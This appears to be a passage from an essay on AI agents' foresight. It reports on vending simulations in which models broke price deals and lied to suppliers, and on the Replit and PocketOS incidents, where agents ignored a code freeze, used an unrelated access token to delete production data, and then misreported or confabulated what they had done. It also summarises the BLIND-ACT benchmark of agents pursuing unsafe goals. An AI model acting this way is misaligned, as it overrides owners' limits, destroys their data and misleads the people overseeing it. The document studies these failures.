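Andon Labs also tests models by giving them all the same job, running a simulated vending business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs the business for a simulated year, dealing with daily fees, disruptions and suppliers who may try to cheat it, and its score is the average over five runs.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon Labs had earlier estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in a year on Vending-Bench 2, though a business with rivals might well earn less.

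Some of the models' worst behaviour on this test is evidence of foresight. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could control the competitor's supplies. Fable 5 also told a supplier, falsely, that another distributor had quoted a lower price, which makes sense only as a way to get the supplier to lower its own price. Fable 5 could have learned this tactic from a book on haggling, but it used it in a suitable situation.

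A low balance can have causes other than poor foresight. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessors and engaged in much less deception. It may have earned less partly because it wouldn't use some of the tactics that had worked for them.

### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent part of July 2025 building an app by describing it to a coding agent from Replit. After nine days the agent deleted the app's production database, which held live records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

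Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing without permission, but nothing in the software enforced this instruction. SaaStr mentions eleven warnings in capital letters about changes during freezes. It isn't certain that all eleven concerned the freeze, because The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's remark about them just after describing another fault, a 4,000-record database of fictional people that the agent had created.

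80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent admitting that it ran "npm run db:push" without permission. A command with this name usually changes a database's structure to match the program's code, and it can destroy data. The code freeze was the clearest warning against running it. The agent's searches of the database had also been coming back empty, which was a reason to stop and find out why.

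The agent first told Lemkin that the database appeared to be empty and that something must have cleared it since his last login. Later it said that it had run the command because it panicked at the empty results. It also said that the data couldn't be restored, but the restore function worked when Lemkin tried it. SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups, so it stated a guess about them as fact.

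The damage was so great because the agent had too much access. The app used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realized. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by separating the two automatically and developing a mode in which the agent can only plan.

It is less clear why the agent ran the command. If its searches really came back empty, it may have concluded that there was no data to lose. But that wouldn't explain why it ignored the freeze, because it could have followed an instruction to leave everything alone without predicting anything about databases.

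### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production data of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. In Wunderlich's tests, Opus 4.6 had been one of only five models to answer the car-wash question correctly every time.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane explains that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Its rules prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless the user asked for them. When some login details didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

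To do that, it needed an access token. In an unrelated file, it found one that Crane had created for managing web addresses. It used the token to send a single request, which in nine seconds deleted the volume holding the production data and its backups.

The agent had several reasons to stop before sending the request. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it was using a token meant for another job. It could also have checked which systems used the volume, and Railway's documentation states that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

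When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't verified this. If that is accurate, the agent did predict a consequence, but got it wrong because it lacked a fact. An engineer who was equally unsure would probably have asked first. But Crane hadn't known that the token could delete storage either, so people can make the same kind of mistake about what a system allows.

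Railway's Abdelwahab acknowledges in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company's programming interface carried out deletion requests immediately, while users who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface. Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular tasks. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but that the process didn't make clear which one to choose. By either account, the agent had far more access than its task required.

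Abdelwahab also argues that agents have no real sense of how far the damage from an action can spread, and often misunderstand the difference between staging and production. That fits this case, but Railway has an interest in this explanation because its own system deleted the data without asking for confirmation. Crane puts most of the blame on Cursor and Railway.

Early reports of such incidents can be out of date within days. Crane wrote that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and lost all later data, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also lists significant data loss. Abdelwahab says that Railway has since recovered all the data.

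Newer models have made similar mistakes. Antipov (2026) reported on a Russian security site, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes how the model mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns junctions, which are folders that link to other folders. Deleting what seems to be inside one can remove files elsewhere, a modern example of the ramification problem.

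In these cases the agents apparently knew what deletion does but were wrong about what they were deleting. Even an accurate world model predicts wrongly if the agent is mistaken about the current state. Agents could often avoid this kind of error by checking what they were about to delete, but not by knowing more about the effects of commands.

### Why an apology is weak evidence

The agents' apologies make it sound as if they knew at the time that their actions were wrong. Replit's agent called the deletion a catastrophic failure, and the Cursor agent listed the rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the details of the incident because some come from the chatbot itself.

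By the time a model apologises for the damage, the conversation already contains the command, the result and the user's angry messages. Another model could read the same conversation and write much the same apology without having made any of the decisions. Developers also train chatbots to give answers that people like, and an upset user is likely to prefer a full confession. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* similarly attributes such behaviour to the obsequiousness of ordinary chatbots.

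Parts of an apology can be checked against the session record, which should show, for example, whether the Cursor agent opened Railway's documentation. But the record can't confirm that the agent "guessed" the deletion would be limited to staging, unless the agent wrote something to that effect beforehand. It may never have considered the question and produced the guess only afterward, to explain what it had done.

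Agents also get checkable details wrong. Replit's agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been building the app for nine days. After Claudius claimed to be a person in a blazer, its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation.

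The word "panicked" is no better evidence of an inner state. A follower of Haugeland would add that the agent had nothing to lose, unlike Lemkin, whose records were at risk.

What an agent wrote before it acted is much better evidence of what it foresaw. Researchers could also restore a session to the moment before the deletion and ask several copies of the agent what the command would remove. If most said it would remove live data, the original agent probably had the information it needed. But the question might prompt the copies to think of something the original had overlooked, so this test would show only that the agent could have foreseen the result.

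### A test of agents that carry on regardless

Incidents can't show how often agents make such mistakes, because sessions in which an agent leaves the database alone don't get into the news. They also can't show whether agents make more of these mistakes than human engineers, who delete databases too, because nobody gave the engineers the same tasks and access. The models also change quickly. Those in Project Vend were already out of date when PocketOS lost its data, and Anthropic has released several more since.

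Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, put nine models through the same situations. Their test, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer, which the agent operates with a mouse and keyboard. It measures what they call blind goal-directedness, the tendency to pursue a goal even when it is infeasible, unsafe or wrong in context. There are 30 tasks of each of these kinds:

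- The request is harmless until the agent sees the context. For example, a user asks it to copy the contents of a file into a comment on someone's post, and the file contains a death threat.
- The request is ambiguous. A user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts, and the wrong one deletes all the files.
- The goal is contradictory or impossible. A user wants to protect confidential files by giving everyone permission to read and change them, or to reserve 20,000 gigabytes on a 54-gigabyte disk.

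A language model judged every run. It recorded whether the agent showed an intention to take the undesired action and whether it completed that action:

| Model | Showed the intention | Completed the action |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| Average of all nine | 80.8% | 41.3% |

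Llama completed few of these actions because it wasn't very good at using a computer. A low rate of harm can therefore come from incompetence, and such a model might do more damage if its skills improved without better judgement.

The rates don't measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced the behaviour. The judge also seems slightly too strict. In a check on 48 of GPT-4.1's runs, about one in eleven of those it marked as blindly goal-directed were acceptable according to human reviewers.

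The agents' reasoning during the tasks is more informative than their later apologies. Before changing the permissions on the confidential files, o4-mini wrote that the requested setting was insecure and recommended a safer one, but then typed the command for the insecure setting. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the 20,000-gigabyte request was unsafe and unrealistic, then continued because the user had asked for it. Both models had identified the problem, whereas the agents that ran the wrong script without opening it were missing information they could easily have found.

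Some models did much better when told to pause before each step and reflect on the context. Claude Opus 4's rate of undesired intentions fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%. These models could evidently recognize many of the problems when prompted to look for them. But BLIND-ACT, like SaliTrap, has no matching tasks in which the request is fine, so it doesn't measure whether the prompt also made the agents refuse requests they should have carried out.

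BLIND-ACT's rates are for models from 2025 or earlier. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) compared two somewhat newer models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus, on 300 tasks and sorted their failures in a similar way. In some, the agent never looked at the evidence, for instance when it ran a script without reading it. In others, it saw the evidence but didn't recognize a disguised threat, or it recognized harmful content but didn't see the next step as something to refuse. Opus avoided some of Sonnet's failures, but both models failed on other tasks. Better reasoning can help a model recognize a disguised threat, but it helps little if the agent never opens the file that contains the evidence.

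*BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests 13 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, over longer sessions. It measures unsafe actions as well as how often agents complete or refuse harmless tasks. These measures can help distinguish an agent that recognizes danger from one that is merely reluctant to act.
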